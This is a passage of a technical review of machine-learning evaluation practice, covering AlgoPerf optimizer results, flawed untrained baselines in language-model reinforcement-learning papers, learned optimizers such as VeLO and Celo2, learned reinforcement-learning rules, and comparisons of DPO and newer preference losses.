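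*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) reports the results of that competition. In the external-tuning track, five entries beat the baseline, and the winner used Distributed Shampoo, a matrix-based optimizer. In the self-tuning track, only the winner, Schedule-Free AdamW, was competitive with the baseline, which the organizers had tuned specifically for that track. Schedule-Free AdamW averages the weights over time instead of following a planned decline in the learning rate.

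An updated Schedule-Free AdamW also ranked first among the 13 self-tuning entries in the 2026 results, although it reached the target on only six of the nine tasks. AdEMAMix, which adds a slow running average of past gradients to AdamW, nominally came second. But the entrants had set this average to phase in over 500,000 steps, and the training runs lasted between about 8,000 and 113,000 steps, so the entry was in effect a well-tuned AdamW, as Kasimbeg and colleagues point out. A version in which the slow average took effect came twelfth.

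The ranking also depends on the exact targets. Muon came sixth, but would have come first if all the targets had been 12% easier. It often narrowly missed the required quality, and AlgoPerf gives no credit for near misses.

### Baselines in language-model reinforcement learning

When researchers fine-tune a language model with reinforcement learning, the baseline is often the same model before training. This baseline needs only evaluation settings, such as the prompt, the maximum answer length and the program that extracts the final answer. Poor settings can make the untrained model look much worse than it is.

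*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) compared the scores that seven widely discussed papers reported for their untrained models with official figures or standardized evaluations. Most of the papers had reported much lower scores than these, and in quite a few cases the trained model was worse than the untrained one under a proper evaluation.

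One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on the MATH-500 test after training with random rewards. Its score for the untrained model was 49.4%, while Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3%. Graphcore Research's summary of *Spurious Rewards* estimates what remains of the claimed gains after subtracting this difference. The last column below repeats the subtraction without rounding.

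| Reward | Claimed gain | Gain over a 64.3% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is in the right format | 16.4 | 1.5 |
| Random | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Answer is wrong | 24.6 | 9.7 |
| Answer is right | 28.8 | 13.9 |

The subtraction assumes that a better evaluation would raise only the untrained model's score. A reader of the LessWrong version objected that it might raise every score by 15 points, leaving the gains intact. Chandak and colleagues agreed that all the models should ideally go through the same evaluation, but said that, to their knowledge, the papers' trained models had not been released. The reader reasonably concluded that the original papers had provided insufficient evidence, not that they were wrong.

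Spurious Rewards later reported that its results held across several prompts. It also found that the untrained model scored 19.4 points higher with a prompt containing meaningless placeholder text than with its default prompt. This supports the critics' point about evaluation settings, since changing the prompt alone raised the score almost as much as training with random rewards did. The version published in 2026 still reports a 21.4-point gain from random rewards.

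*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), another of the seven papers, reports that training on a single mathematics problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%. In a revised abstract, Wang and colleagues say that 8.6 points of this 37.6-point gain go beyond correcting the answer format, which leaves 29 points due to format. The trained model also benefited from selection, because the researchers saved a checkpoint every 20 steps, for up to 2,000 steps, and reported the one with the best average on the six test benchmarks.

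Their lowest baseline is 3.2%, for the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-1.5B, which rose to 43.6% after training on one problem. One problem probably did not teach the model that much mathematics. When Lyu (2026) later tested the same untrained model in *Same Answer, New Box*, almost all of its outputs ran on until they hit the length limit, which suggests that the baseline was low at least partly because the model failed to stop.

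Lyu also made the comparison that the LessWrong reader had asked for, using other models with public weights. He scored the same stored outputs twice, once with answer-extraction programs from public code and once with a program that accepts an answer either inside a special box or in ordinary text. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, four models with about 7 billion parameters gained an average of 22.5 points when scored with the public programs, but 4.0 points when scored with Lyu's. The other 18.5 points, or 82% of the gain, came from trained models putting their answers in the box, which the public programs checked first.

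The 82% figure doesn't apply to all reinforcement learning. On two mathematics tests, both the trained and untrained models boxed nearly all their answers, so programs that looked only in the box gave almost the same gain as Lyu's. For one 32-billion-parameter model trained with another recipe, almost none of the gain came from format. Lyu also chose which extraction programs to pair with which tests, so 82% is not an estimate of the error in published results.

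The baseline must also get the same number of attempts as the trained model. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time will solve it at least once in eight attempts with probability $1 - 0.7^8 = 94\%$. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe papers that allow the trained model more attempts than the untrained one. They found that several well-known gains shrank or disappeared when both models had the same number of attempts, the same prompts and the same dataset versions.

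Sometimes the baseline is the wrong model. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) first compared its trained model with a checkpoint from an earlier stage than the one training had started from. Correcting this cut the gain on a competition mathematics test from 40.0 points to 1.5, but turned a loss of 0.8 on a general-knowledge test into a gain of 9.5. Nearly all the baseline's scores had matched earlier results when checked, so only the recorded file path revealed the mistake.

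These gains may fail to transfer even when the evaluation is fair. *Model–Task Alignment Drives Distinct RL Outcomes* (2025) found that surprising recipes, such as training with random rewards or one example, fail on tasks unfamiliar to the model, where standard reinforcement learning still works. A comparison on Qwen models and mathematics alone would not reveal this failure, even with a perfect baseline.

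### When needing less tuning is the advance

Equal tuning can also hide the fact that a new method needs less tuning. If the new method works at its default settings and the baseline needs 50 trials, a comparison after 50 trials each will show no gain, although the new method would save its users a great deal of compute. Developers of learned optimizers often make this argument, and it is strong for very large models, because almost nobody can afford to train one several times.

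It is, however, a claim about cost, and the evidence should be a curve of expected best score against tuning budget. Suppose random settings of a new method average 75% with a standard deviation of 1 point, while those of the baseline average 70% with a standard deviation of 3:

| Trials for each method | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 75.0 | 76.5 | 77.5 | 78.2 |
| Baseline | 70.0 | 74.6 | 77.5 | 79.7 |

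The new method is better up to about 100 trials, after which the baseline is better. DiLoCo shows the same pattern in experiments by Kasimbeg and colleagues. Only 1% of its settings failed, compared with at least 70% for the other three optimizers, but NAdamW and Muon overtook it as the tuning budget grew.

These curves depend on the range the settings are drawn from. Widening the range for one method raises its failure rate without changing the method, so researchers should fix the ranges before they see the test tasks and report how they chose them. They should do the same for default settings, because a default found by searching on the test tasks has already used tuning trials, and a user with a new task can't rely on it to work as well. The clearest evidence would come from running both methods on new tasks with defaults chosen in advance, then tuning both and recording how many trials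 the baseline needs to match the new method.

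## Learned optimizers and reinforcement-learning rules

Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* that the search for a learned optimizer already produces good solutions to the search tasks, so the search is worthwhile only if people use the optimizer on new tasks. Developers usually also want the optimizer to work without tuning, so the natural test is to run it on a new task with everything fixed in advance.

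### How a small network trains a larger one

A learned optimizer uses a small neural network where AdamW has a fixed formula. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* describes a common design. For each weight of the model in training, the small network takes in 39 numbers, including the weight's value, its gradient, several running averages of past gradients, and 11 numbers that encode how many steps have passed. It outputs a direction $d$ and a magnitude $m$, and the weight $w$ becomes

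$$w - 0.001\, d\, e^{0.001\, m}.$$

The same small network updates each weight separately, so it can train a model of any size. It has two hidden layers of 32 units and only about 2,400 parameters to set by search.

Newer searches save compute by updating the small network after every 50 steps of a training run instead of waiting for the run to end, but the runs are still short. For the optimizer Celo2, Moudgil and colleagues drew each run's length at random between 100 and 2,000 steps, on a logarithmic scale. Half the runs ended before step 450, and only about one in ten got past step 1,500.

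### Why larger models and longer runs cause trouble

A unit in a hidden layer adds up signals from $n$ units below it. At the start of training the weights are random, so their contributions largely cancel. The optimizer's changes add up, because it moves every weight in the direction that pushes the sum the same way. If every signal has size 1 and every weight changes by 0.001, the sum shifts by 0.1 when $n$ is 100 and by 10 when $n$ is 10,000. A step size that suits the narrow layer is therefore far too large for the wide one.

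The maximal update parametrization (µP) corrects for this by dividing the changes in hidden layers by $n$. It also rescales the initial weights and the output layer. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) explains that a learning rate found on a narrow model then carries over to a wider one, and that researchers have studied this transfer on transformers of up to 10 billion parameters. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under µP* (2025) proves that the transfer holds for deep linear networks, which lack the nonlinear steps of ordinary networks. It also shows that the best learning rate shifts significantly with width under the standard scaling.

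Depth adds to the problem, since a change in one layer alters the input of every layer above it. Errors also accumulate over long runs, because a poor change at one step moves the starting point of the next. At step 50,000, the inputs that encode the step count take values that the small network never received during a search that used 2,000-step runs. µP offers limited help with long runs. According to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), it helps mainly early in training, and longer runs also require changes to the weight decay.

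*A Generalizable Approach to Learning Optimizers* (2021) notes that even the newest learned optimizers at the time had trouble with slightly wider networks on the same task.

### VeLO's search and its failures

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, tried to make the search tasks varied enough that new tasks would resemble them. A program generated as wide a variety of tasks as possible by combining architectures, datasets and loss functions. The tasks ranged from training plain layered networks to training transformers and other learned optimizers. The search took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU-month is one of Google's AI chips running for a month). Runs lasted up to 20,000 steps at first and up to 200,000 in a final phase.

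VeLO has no learning rate to set. A second network takes the loss and the fraction of the run completed as inputs and controls how each layer's weights change, so VeLO can learn its own schedule. The user has to state the length of the run in advance.

On 83 small tasks similar to the search tasks, VeLO always trained faster than Adam, even when Adam was run with 15 learning rates per task. On about half of the tasks, it was more than four times as fast. With a single run per task, VeLO also beat NAdamW with 1,000 settings per task on more than 85% of them. Because the baseline was tuned so thoroughly, this is strong evidence that VeLO works on new tasks from its search distribution, at least for reducing training loss.

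Larger and stranger tasks gave mixed results. VeLO matched or beat the best of 20 settings of Adam on five of six tasks from an industry benchmark, MLCommons. But Metz and colleagues also looked for failures and reported several:

- VeLO fell behind tuned baselines on models with more than about 500 million parameters. On a language model with 8 billion, it did worse than an untuned baseline that used a quarter of the batch size. Few of the search tasks reached even 5% of 500 million parameters.
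- On a network that predicts the properties of crystals, VeLO was far better than the baseline in runs of up to about 150,000 steps. At 200,000 steps, it was worse than the baseline and worse than in its own shorter runs.
- When VeLO simply ran past its stated number of steps, training tended to diverge slowly. When Metz and colleagues restarted it on a partly trained model, the loss often jumped.
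- In reinforcement learning, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk with VeLO under one algorithm, though less well than with Adam. Under another it learned only to stand still.

### An outside test of VeLO

Rezk and colleagues compared VeLO with five standard optimizers on four MLCommons tasks. They left the standard optimizers at default settings, which should have favoured VeLO. The table shows how quickly each optimizer reached a target quality, with a score of 1 meaning it was the fastest on every task. The last column shows VeLO when the run length it was given was 75% of the real one. The other three standard optimizers never scored above 0.25.

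| Target | Adam | NAdamW | VeLO | VeLO, 75% length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, by time | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Training, by steps | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Validation, by time | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Validation, by steps | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.59 |

The training scores contradict VeLO's main claim, since the search had selected VeLO for low training loss. The set-up did put VeLO at a disadvantage, because Rezk and colleagues set the targets from scores at three quarters of the budget. The standard optimizers had finished lowering their learning rates by then, but VeLO makes much of its progress just before the end of the run length it is given. Setting that length to 75% of the actual length removes the disadvantage, and VeLO's training scores hardly changed.

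VeLO's validation scores are much more favorable than the overall conclusion of Rezk and colleagues, who question the value of the whole investment. Measured by time, VeLO reached the validation target on three of the four tasks, and no standard optimizer reached it on more than two. Rezk and colleagues suggest that models overfit late in training on several of the tasks, so an optimizer that fits the training data less closely does better on new data. Consistent with this, VeLO ended with a higher training loss on ImageNet than Adam and its two variants, but the lowest validation loss of all. If they are right, stopping the baselines earlier might have given the same benefit.

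They also dispute that VeLO needs no tuning. Given the full length of the run as input, it reached the training target on the molecule task but not on the advertising task. Given 75% of that length, it reached the target only on the advertising task. Needing the run length is not a disadvantage in itself, since any optimizer with a planned learning-rate decay needs it, including three of the baselines here, but having to experiment with false lengths is a form of tuning.

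### Building the scaling rule into the optimizer

In *µLO*, Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2026) relied on theory instead of a larger search to extend learned optimizers to wider models. They worked out how µP applies to two learned optimizers, one of them with VeLO's architecture, and divided each update to a hidden layer's weights by that layer's number of inputs. Their search used only plain image classifiers 128, 512 and 1,024 units wide, trained for 1,000 steps. They then tested the result with five seeds on each of 35 tasks, which included much wider networks and transformers for images and text.

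The controls show that the scaling rule and the varied search tasks each helped. Optimizers from a search with the same three widths and the same compute, but without the rule, became unstable on wide networks. An optimizer that had the rule but was trained only on 128-unit networks did worse than one trained on all three widths, both on wide networks and in runs of 5,000 steps.

The new optimizers also worked on networks five times as deep and in runs 25 times as long as those in the search. Thérien and colleagues call these results purely empirical, because the theory covers only width.

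Thérien and colleagues compared their optimizers with AdamW and a version of Adam with µP, tuning each baseline over more than 500 settings per task on networks 1,024 units wide. Without µP, good settings for one width can be bad for another, which may partly explain why AdamW did worse on the widest networks. Adam with µP is the fairer comparison, and they report that their optimizers outperformed it too. All these comparisons use training loss, which doesn't measure how well the trained models handle new data.

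### Four tiny search tasks

*Celo* (2025) reduced the search to 24 GPU-hours. The search used four image collections shrunk to 8×8 pixels to learn an update rule and then a schedule for the step size. Celo beat tuned baselines on 17 varied tasks, but the test runs lasted only 2,000 steps. Moudgil and colleagues later attributed Celo's failure on large tasks to the learned schedule.

Their next optimizer, Celo2, leaves the schedule to the user. It also rescales the small network's outputs so that the changes to each layer always have the same average size before the learning rate multiplies them. The small network then controls only the direction and relative size of the changes, so unfamiliar inputs can't cause an enormous step. The search took 4.5 GPU-hours on the same four tasks. Celo2 beat AdamW on the 1.3-billion-parameter language model, where VeLO failed, and kept up with AdamW on the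 three Atari games, where VeLO stalled. Both of VeLO's failures fit the weaknesses that Metz and colleagues themselves described.

Moudgil and colleagues describe the 1.3-billion-parameter model as six orders of magnitude larger than the search tasks, measured by parameter count. The model's layers were 2,048 units wide, about 64 times as wide as the 32-unit network that the later paper on ELO gives for the same four tasks. It was trained for roughly 10,000 steps, five times as many as the longest search run. The 50,000-step test used a much smaller image model, so no test combined the largest model with the longest training run.

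Celo2's best learning rate did not transfer between model sizes. It was 0.00046 for a language model with 30 million parameters and 0.00002 for one with 1.3 billion, about 23 times lower. AdamW's best learning rate fell even more.

The comparison with AdamW has two further weaknesses. First, Moudgil and colleagues made many design choices by checking the loss of the 30-million-parameter language model, so that model served as a selection task, and the larger language models resemble it. Second, one of these choices was how quickly Celo2 discounts old squared gradients. They tried four values and kept 0.95, but left AdamW's equivalent setting at 0.999. However, they searched AdamW's learning rates more finely than Celo2's. The Atari games are a cleaner test because they had no apparent influence on the design.

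*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* describes ELO, which changes the search to expose the optimizer to more late-stage training. It saves a model's state where the loss was lowest and often resumes from there instead of from random weights. This makes the search unstable at first, so the small network begins by imitating an established optimizer and gradually takes over from it. The search takes less than seven GPU-hours. For a simple learned optimizer training an image transformer on ImageNet, the new search raised accuracy from 32.1% to 75.2%, averaged over three seeds, without changing the small network's design. A version based on Celo2 reached 76.4%, compared with 74.0% for AdamW.

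On language models, this version beat both AdamW and Muon at 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon was better at 1.3 billion. The two smaller models had also influenced ELO's design. For example, resuming from saved states 10% of the time worked best on a small image task, but the designers chose 80% because it worked better on the 124-million-parameter model. The loss to Muon at 1.3 billion is therefore a cleaner test of generalization than the two wins. The designers say their optimizers generalize less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones.

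| Optimizer | Search tasks | Most distant tests | Tuning of the baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | Very many varied tasks, up to 200,000 steps | 8 billion parameters; over 200,000 steps; robot control | 15 to 1,000 settings on small tasks; varied on large ones | Better on small tasks, worse on the most distant ones |
| µLO | Classifiers 128 to 1,024 wide, 1,000 steps | Wider networks; 5 times the depth; 25 times the length | Over 500 settings per task, at width 1,024 | Lower training loss |
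| Celo | Four 8×8 image tasks | 17 tasks, 2,000 steps | Tuned | Better, but later failed on large tasks |
| Celo2 | Four 8×8 image tasks, up to 2,000 steps | 1.3 billion parameters; 50,000 steps; Atari | At least seven learning rates in most tests | Better than AdamW on text and images, level on Atari |
| ELO with Celo2 | Four 8×8 image tasks, with resumed runs | 1.3 billion parameters; 50,000 steps | Seven learning rates; four weight decays | Better than AdamW; worse than Muon at 1.3 billion |

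### Rules for reinforcement learning

Unlike an optimizer, which only specifies how to change the weights, a reinforcement-learning rule also specifies what the agent should predict, such as its future reward, and how those predictions should affect its choice of actions. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues searched for an entire rule of this kind, which they called the Learned Policy Gradient. The search used only toy environments such as grid worlds, but agents trained with the rule also learned to play Atari games. They describe the agents' performance as "non-trivial", a much weaker claim than beating the best hand-designed rules. *Learning to Optimize for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that learned rules generalized better when a later project had a program choose the grid worlds.

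Junhyuk Oh and others returned to the problem with far more compute in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, published in Nature in 2025. In their method, DiscoRL, a neural network takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions and outputs targets that the agent learns to match. The search then changes this network in ways that would have earned the agent more reward.

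The first rule, Disco57, came from a search on 57 Atari games. It outperformed existing rules on those games, but that is evidence only about the tasks used in the search. Better evidence that it works on other tasks comes from two benchmarks the search did not use. Disco57 beat established algorithms on Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, and was competitive on the survival game Crafter.

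The team found Disco103, the rule it released, by searching on 103 games, including Procgen. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, write that Disco103 matches or surpasses hand-designed rules on Atari, Procgen and Crafter. Of these three benchmarks, only Crafter was not used in the search.

DiscoRL's experiments also tested how the choice of search tasks affects the resulting rule. Rules found on more games did better on Procgen, and a rule found on 57 grid worlds did much worse on Atari than Disco57 did. The second result is less surprising, because Disco57 was found on Atari games.

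### Outside tests of DiscoRL

In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) compared Disco103 with DQN, a hand-designed algorithm from the 2010s, on six tasks. Gaspard also used DiscoRL's procedure to find a new rule, GREMLIN, on 16 games that were random neural networks. The table shows the average score of five agents per rule; higher is better.

| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
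| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

DQN beat Disco103 on four of the six tasks, and on Seaquest the difference is smaller than its standard error. Breakout and Space Invaders are among the Atari games on which the DiscoRL team had searched, so unfamiliar games can't explain those two losses. Gaspard's agents were very small networks that received 128 bytes of game memory instead of images and trained for a small fraction of the usual time, and any of these changes could have hurt the rule's performance. DQN also always took its best action during evaluation, while the other agents chose theirs partly at random, which may have favoured DQN. The result is weak evidence against DiscoRL as its designers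 used it, but it is a reason for caution about using the released rule on a small agent.

GREMLIN closed more of the gap to DQN on new tasks from the search distribution than on tasks outside it. On four random games that the search had not used, it closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. On the six human-designed tasks, it closed 19 to 65% of the gap between the untrained rule and DQN, going by the averages in the table. Every random game lasted 128 steps and gave a reward at each step, but some of the human-designed tasks last much longer and rarely give rewards. Gaspard ran the search only once, with far less compute than the DiscoRL team used, so a longer search might close more of the gap.

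Luo and Li applied Disco103 to tasks in which two agents learn to cooperate. In these tasks, the team's score can rise even if one agent fails to learn. In a short navigation experiment, the team's score rose by 1.07 points. But when Luo and Li paired the Disco103-trained agent with an untrained version of its partner, the pair scored 0.12 points less than two untrained agents. The team had improved either because the partner improved or because the two agents had adapted to each other.

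With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO, a standard hand-designed multi-agent algorithm, both in its original team and with unfamiliar partners. In the cooking game Overcooked, agents trained with MAPPO scored 18.5 with their original partners. With unfamiliar partners, they scored 3.0, while Disco103's agents scored 10.0. Whether Disco103 transfers to cooperative tasks therefore depends on the length of training and the agent's partners.

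### What made transfer work

Varied search tasks helped in almost every comparison that isolated their effect, including the three widths in µLO and the larger sets of games in DiscoRL. Existing tasks can also be varied without adding datasets. Celo2's search randomly rescaled the weights of the models in training, so the same four tasks produced gradients of many sizes. Without this rescaling, the validation loss of the 30-million-parameter language model was 4.42 instead of 3.81.

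However, the available compute limits how varied a search can be. VeLO had by far the most varied search of the five optimizers but still failed on large models, which took too much compute to include. The later optimizers generalized further by controlling the size of the weight changes directly, either with µP or by rescaling the outputs. In Celo2, removing the rescaling raised the loss from 3.81 to 3.96.

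Simpler rules also did better. Letting Celo2's small network choose a magnitude as well as a direction raised the loss to 3.90, and doubling the width of its hidden layers raised it to 3.86. Moudgil and colleagues do not report the spread across seeds for these figures, so the smaller differences may be noise. Goldie and colleagues' comparison of search methods suggests the same for reinforcement learning, since the loss functions that transferred best had stayed close to a hand-written one.

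Some of this success comes from the hand-designed methods that the newer optimizers contain. Celo2 uses a step from Muon that makes the changes to a layer more even across directions, and it leaves some of the weights to AdamW. In one test on the 124-million-parameter model, Celo2 and Muon differed only in the input to that step. Muon used a running average of gradients, while Celo2 used the output of its small network. Their final losses were 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon. The learned part transferred from tiny images to text without doing any harm, but it added almost nothing to a good hand-designed optimizer. ELO imitates AdamW or Muon early on, so its ability to generalize may also come partly from them.

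The papers on Celo2 and ELO test no model larger than 1.3 billion parameters. They start every model from random weights, so they don't show whether these optimizers can fine-tune an already trained model, which VeLO had trouble doing. They also don't report repeating their searches, so it is unclear how often the same method would produce an equally good optimizer. The tests of learned reinforcement-learning rules cover games and simulated control tasks, but not fine-tuning a language model.

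## Whether newer preference losses beat DPO

Companies fine-tune language models partly on judgements of which of two answers is better. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, does this with a single loss function. Researchers have since proposed dozens of replacements, and another, DiscoPOP, was generated by a language model. Many of these were claimed to beat DPO, and several teams have tested these claims by training models with the different losses and comparing the results.

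### The DPO loss

Each training example consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Before DPO, developers used such pairs to train a separate reward model. They then used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. DPO replaces both steps with

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_w - r_l)\big), \qquad r = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

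Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before this training. The log-ratio $r$ is the log of the first probability divided by the second, and $r_w$ and $r_l$ are its values for the preferred and the rejected answer. $r_w$ is positive if training has made the preferred answer more likely, and $r_w - r_l$ is how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns this difference into a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that a person would choose $y_w$.

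At the start of training both log-ratios are zero, so $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training raises the preferred answer's log-probability by 4 and lowers the rejected one's by 6. The difference between the log-ratios is then 10, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to $-\log\sigma(1) = 0.31$. A smaller $\beta$ requires a larger difference for the same loss, so it lets the model move further from the reference model.

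### What IPO, SimPO and ORPO change

The DPO loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so training can go on widening the gap on a pair that the model already ranks correctly. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) sets a target for the difference instead:

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(r_w - r_l - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, IPO's target difference is 5, so training shrinks the difference for a pair that has reached 10. The main argument for IPO was that it overfits less.

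Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) drops the reference model. It scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, $\ell = \frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and adds a margin $\gamma$:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\ell_w - \ell_l) - \gamma\big).$$

SimPO divides each answer's log-probability by its length $|y|$, so long answers don't get extreme scores just because they have more tokens. The preferred answer's average log-probability per token must exceed the other answer's by $\gamma/\beta$ before $\sigma$ passes one half. SimPO reported higher benchmark scores than DPO, and it uses less memory because it doesn't load a second model.

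Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) was meant to shorten the pipeline. Developers normally run supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good answers, before they use DPO. ORPO combines the two stages. With $p = e^{\ell}$, a kind of average probability per token, its loss is

$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p_w \;-\; \lambda \log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\Big).$$

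The $-\log p_w$ term is the imitation part, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the comparison. If $p_w = 0.6$ and $p_l = 0.5$, the odds are 1.5 and 1, and the $\sigma$ term equals 0.6.

### The gains that papers report

*ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a loss that replaces SimPO's two settings with a single margin calculated from the data. The paper compares this loss with earlier ones on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares each answer with one from a fixed opponent. The table gives DPO's win rate after a correction for answer length, and the other losses' leads over DPO in points.

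| Model | DPO | IPO | ORPO | SimPO | ξ-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 40.2 | −4.3 | −8.6 | +3.6 | +6.9 |
| Llama-3 8B, pairs from a stronger reward model | 51.9 | −11.3 | −15.4 | +3.7 | +5.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.3 | +2.0 | +3.7 | +9.9 | +12.9 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 70.4 | −7.8 | −14.2 | +2.0 | +5.0 |

SimPO and ξ-DPO appear to beat DPO on all four models when win rates are corrected for length, but most of their lead depends on that correction. Without it, SimPO is 0.1 to 1.9 points behind DPO on three of the models, and ξ-DPO is within about a point of DPO on the same three. Both keep a large lead only on Mistral. The correction is reasonable because judges tend to favour longer answers, but the gain is mostly similar win rates with shorter answers, which supports a narrower claim than that the newer methods are better.

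Some comparisons may also have used a poorly tuned DPO. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that untuned baselines are common in this field too.

### Eight losses with one search

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight losses using the same two-stage training. For chat models, they fine-tuned a base model on about 208,000 conversations, then trained it on 61,000 preference pairs. They tried at least six values of $\beta$ for each loss and, in most cases, four learning rates. However, they tried only one learning rate and one ratio of $\gamma$ to $\beta$ for SimPO on the 8-billion-parameter model. They also left out the lowest learning rate for DPO and IPO on the Llama models because scores had already been falling as the learning rate decreased.

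To fit ORPO and a related loss, ASFT, into this pipeline, Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the imitation term into a separate SFT stage and multiplied the log-odds by a new parameter $\beta$, where $\beta = 1$ gives the original formula. In its published single-stage form, ORPO scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. With a separate SFT stage and no imitation term in the loss, it scored 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%. With a separate SFT stage and the imitation term still in the loss, it scored 13.4%. This may explain why ORPO did so badly on three of the four models in the table from Fan and colleagues, if they trained it in its original form.

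Tuning the new $\beta$ added another 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT on the 8B model. In summarizing Reddit posts, it raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points, to 87.2%. Tuned DPO won 91.2%, so ASFT at $\beta = 1$ would have appeared 47 points worse, nearly all because $\beta$ had not been tuned.

The next table gives the results after the full search. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO compare the two answers, while the other four losses mainly score each answer on its own.

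| Loss | Summaries, 3B model | Chat, 8B model | Chat, 8B, mean of three best settings | Mathematics, 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 91.2 | 26.8 | 26.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 91.4 | 28.2 | 27.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 91.6 | 27.7 | 27.0 | 31.5 |
| ORPO (two-stage) | 90.2 | 28.3 | 25.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | 92.6 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 30.8 |
| NCA | 91.8 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 91.4 | 23.2 | 22.8 | 31.0 |
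| ASFT | 87.2 | 20.8 | 20.3 | 30.8 |

Models trained with seven of the eight losses beat the reference summaries in 90 to 93% of comparisons. With 500 posts, the standard error is about 1.3 points, which is too large to rank the seven. Scores this close to 100% also leave little room for one loss to do much better than the others.

None of the three newer comparison losses clearly beats DPO on the 8B model either. ORPO's lead of 1.4 points is only slightly larger than its standard error, and ORPO falls behind DPO when each loss is scored by the average of its three best settings rather than by its single best.

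The difference between the two groups is larger. On the 8B model, the losses that compare answers averaged 5.1 points more than the losses that score each answer alone. To test this, Gorbatovski and colleagues calculated how often a random split of the eight losses into two groups of four would give a difference at least as large. There are 70 such splits, and theirs gave the largest difference, so $p = 1/70 = 0.014$, the smallest value this test can produce.

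The p-value of 1/70 is meaningful evidence only if the researchers chose the groups without looking at the scores, because splitting any eight different scores into the top four and the bottom four gives that value. The grouping also involves some judgement. Cal-DPO's loss contains both a term that compares the two answers and terms that score each one, so it could arguably go in either group, and moving it would break the perfect separation.

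The replications are more convincing. Once the grouping was set, the two groups of losses also did not overlap on Mistral 7B, on all three chat measures, and on the 14B model's average mathematics score. The groups did overlap on a 7B model learning mathematics, and on a 3B chat model the difference was only 0.5 points on the length-corrected measure. In a more direct test, Gorbatovski and colleagues tried two other ways of scoring answers in both kinds of loss. The version that compared answers did better in all four tests, by 0.2 to 0.3 points at 7B and by 0.9 and 2.4 points at 14B.

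### Why comparing answers may work better

Suppose a model scores the preferred answer $s_w = 3$ and the rejected one $s_l = 2$. A loss that depends only on their difference is $-\log\sigma(3-2) = 0.31$, and subtracting 2.5 from both scores doesn't change it. A loss that treats each answer separately, such as $-\log\sigma(s_w) - \log\sigma(-s_l)$, falls from 2.18 to 0.95 after the same subtraction, even though the ranking of the answers hasn't changed. The second kind of loss therefore trains the model partly to shift all the scores for a prompt up or down.

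Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that this effort is wasted when the model has just enough capacity to make the shift but not enough to learn the hard pairs as well. They tested this on networks with one to eight hidden units, running each configuration 1,000 times. When they added a prompt-specific shift to the data, the gap between the two kinds of loss was clearest with three units and disappeared with more than four. Without the shift, there was no gap at any size.

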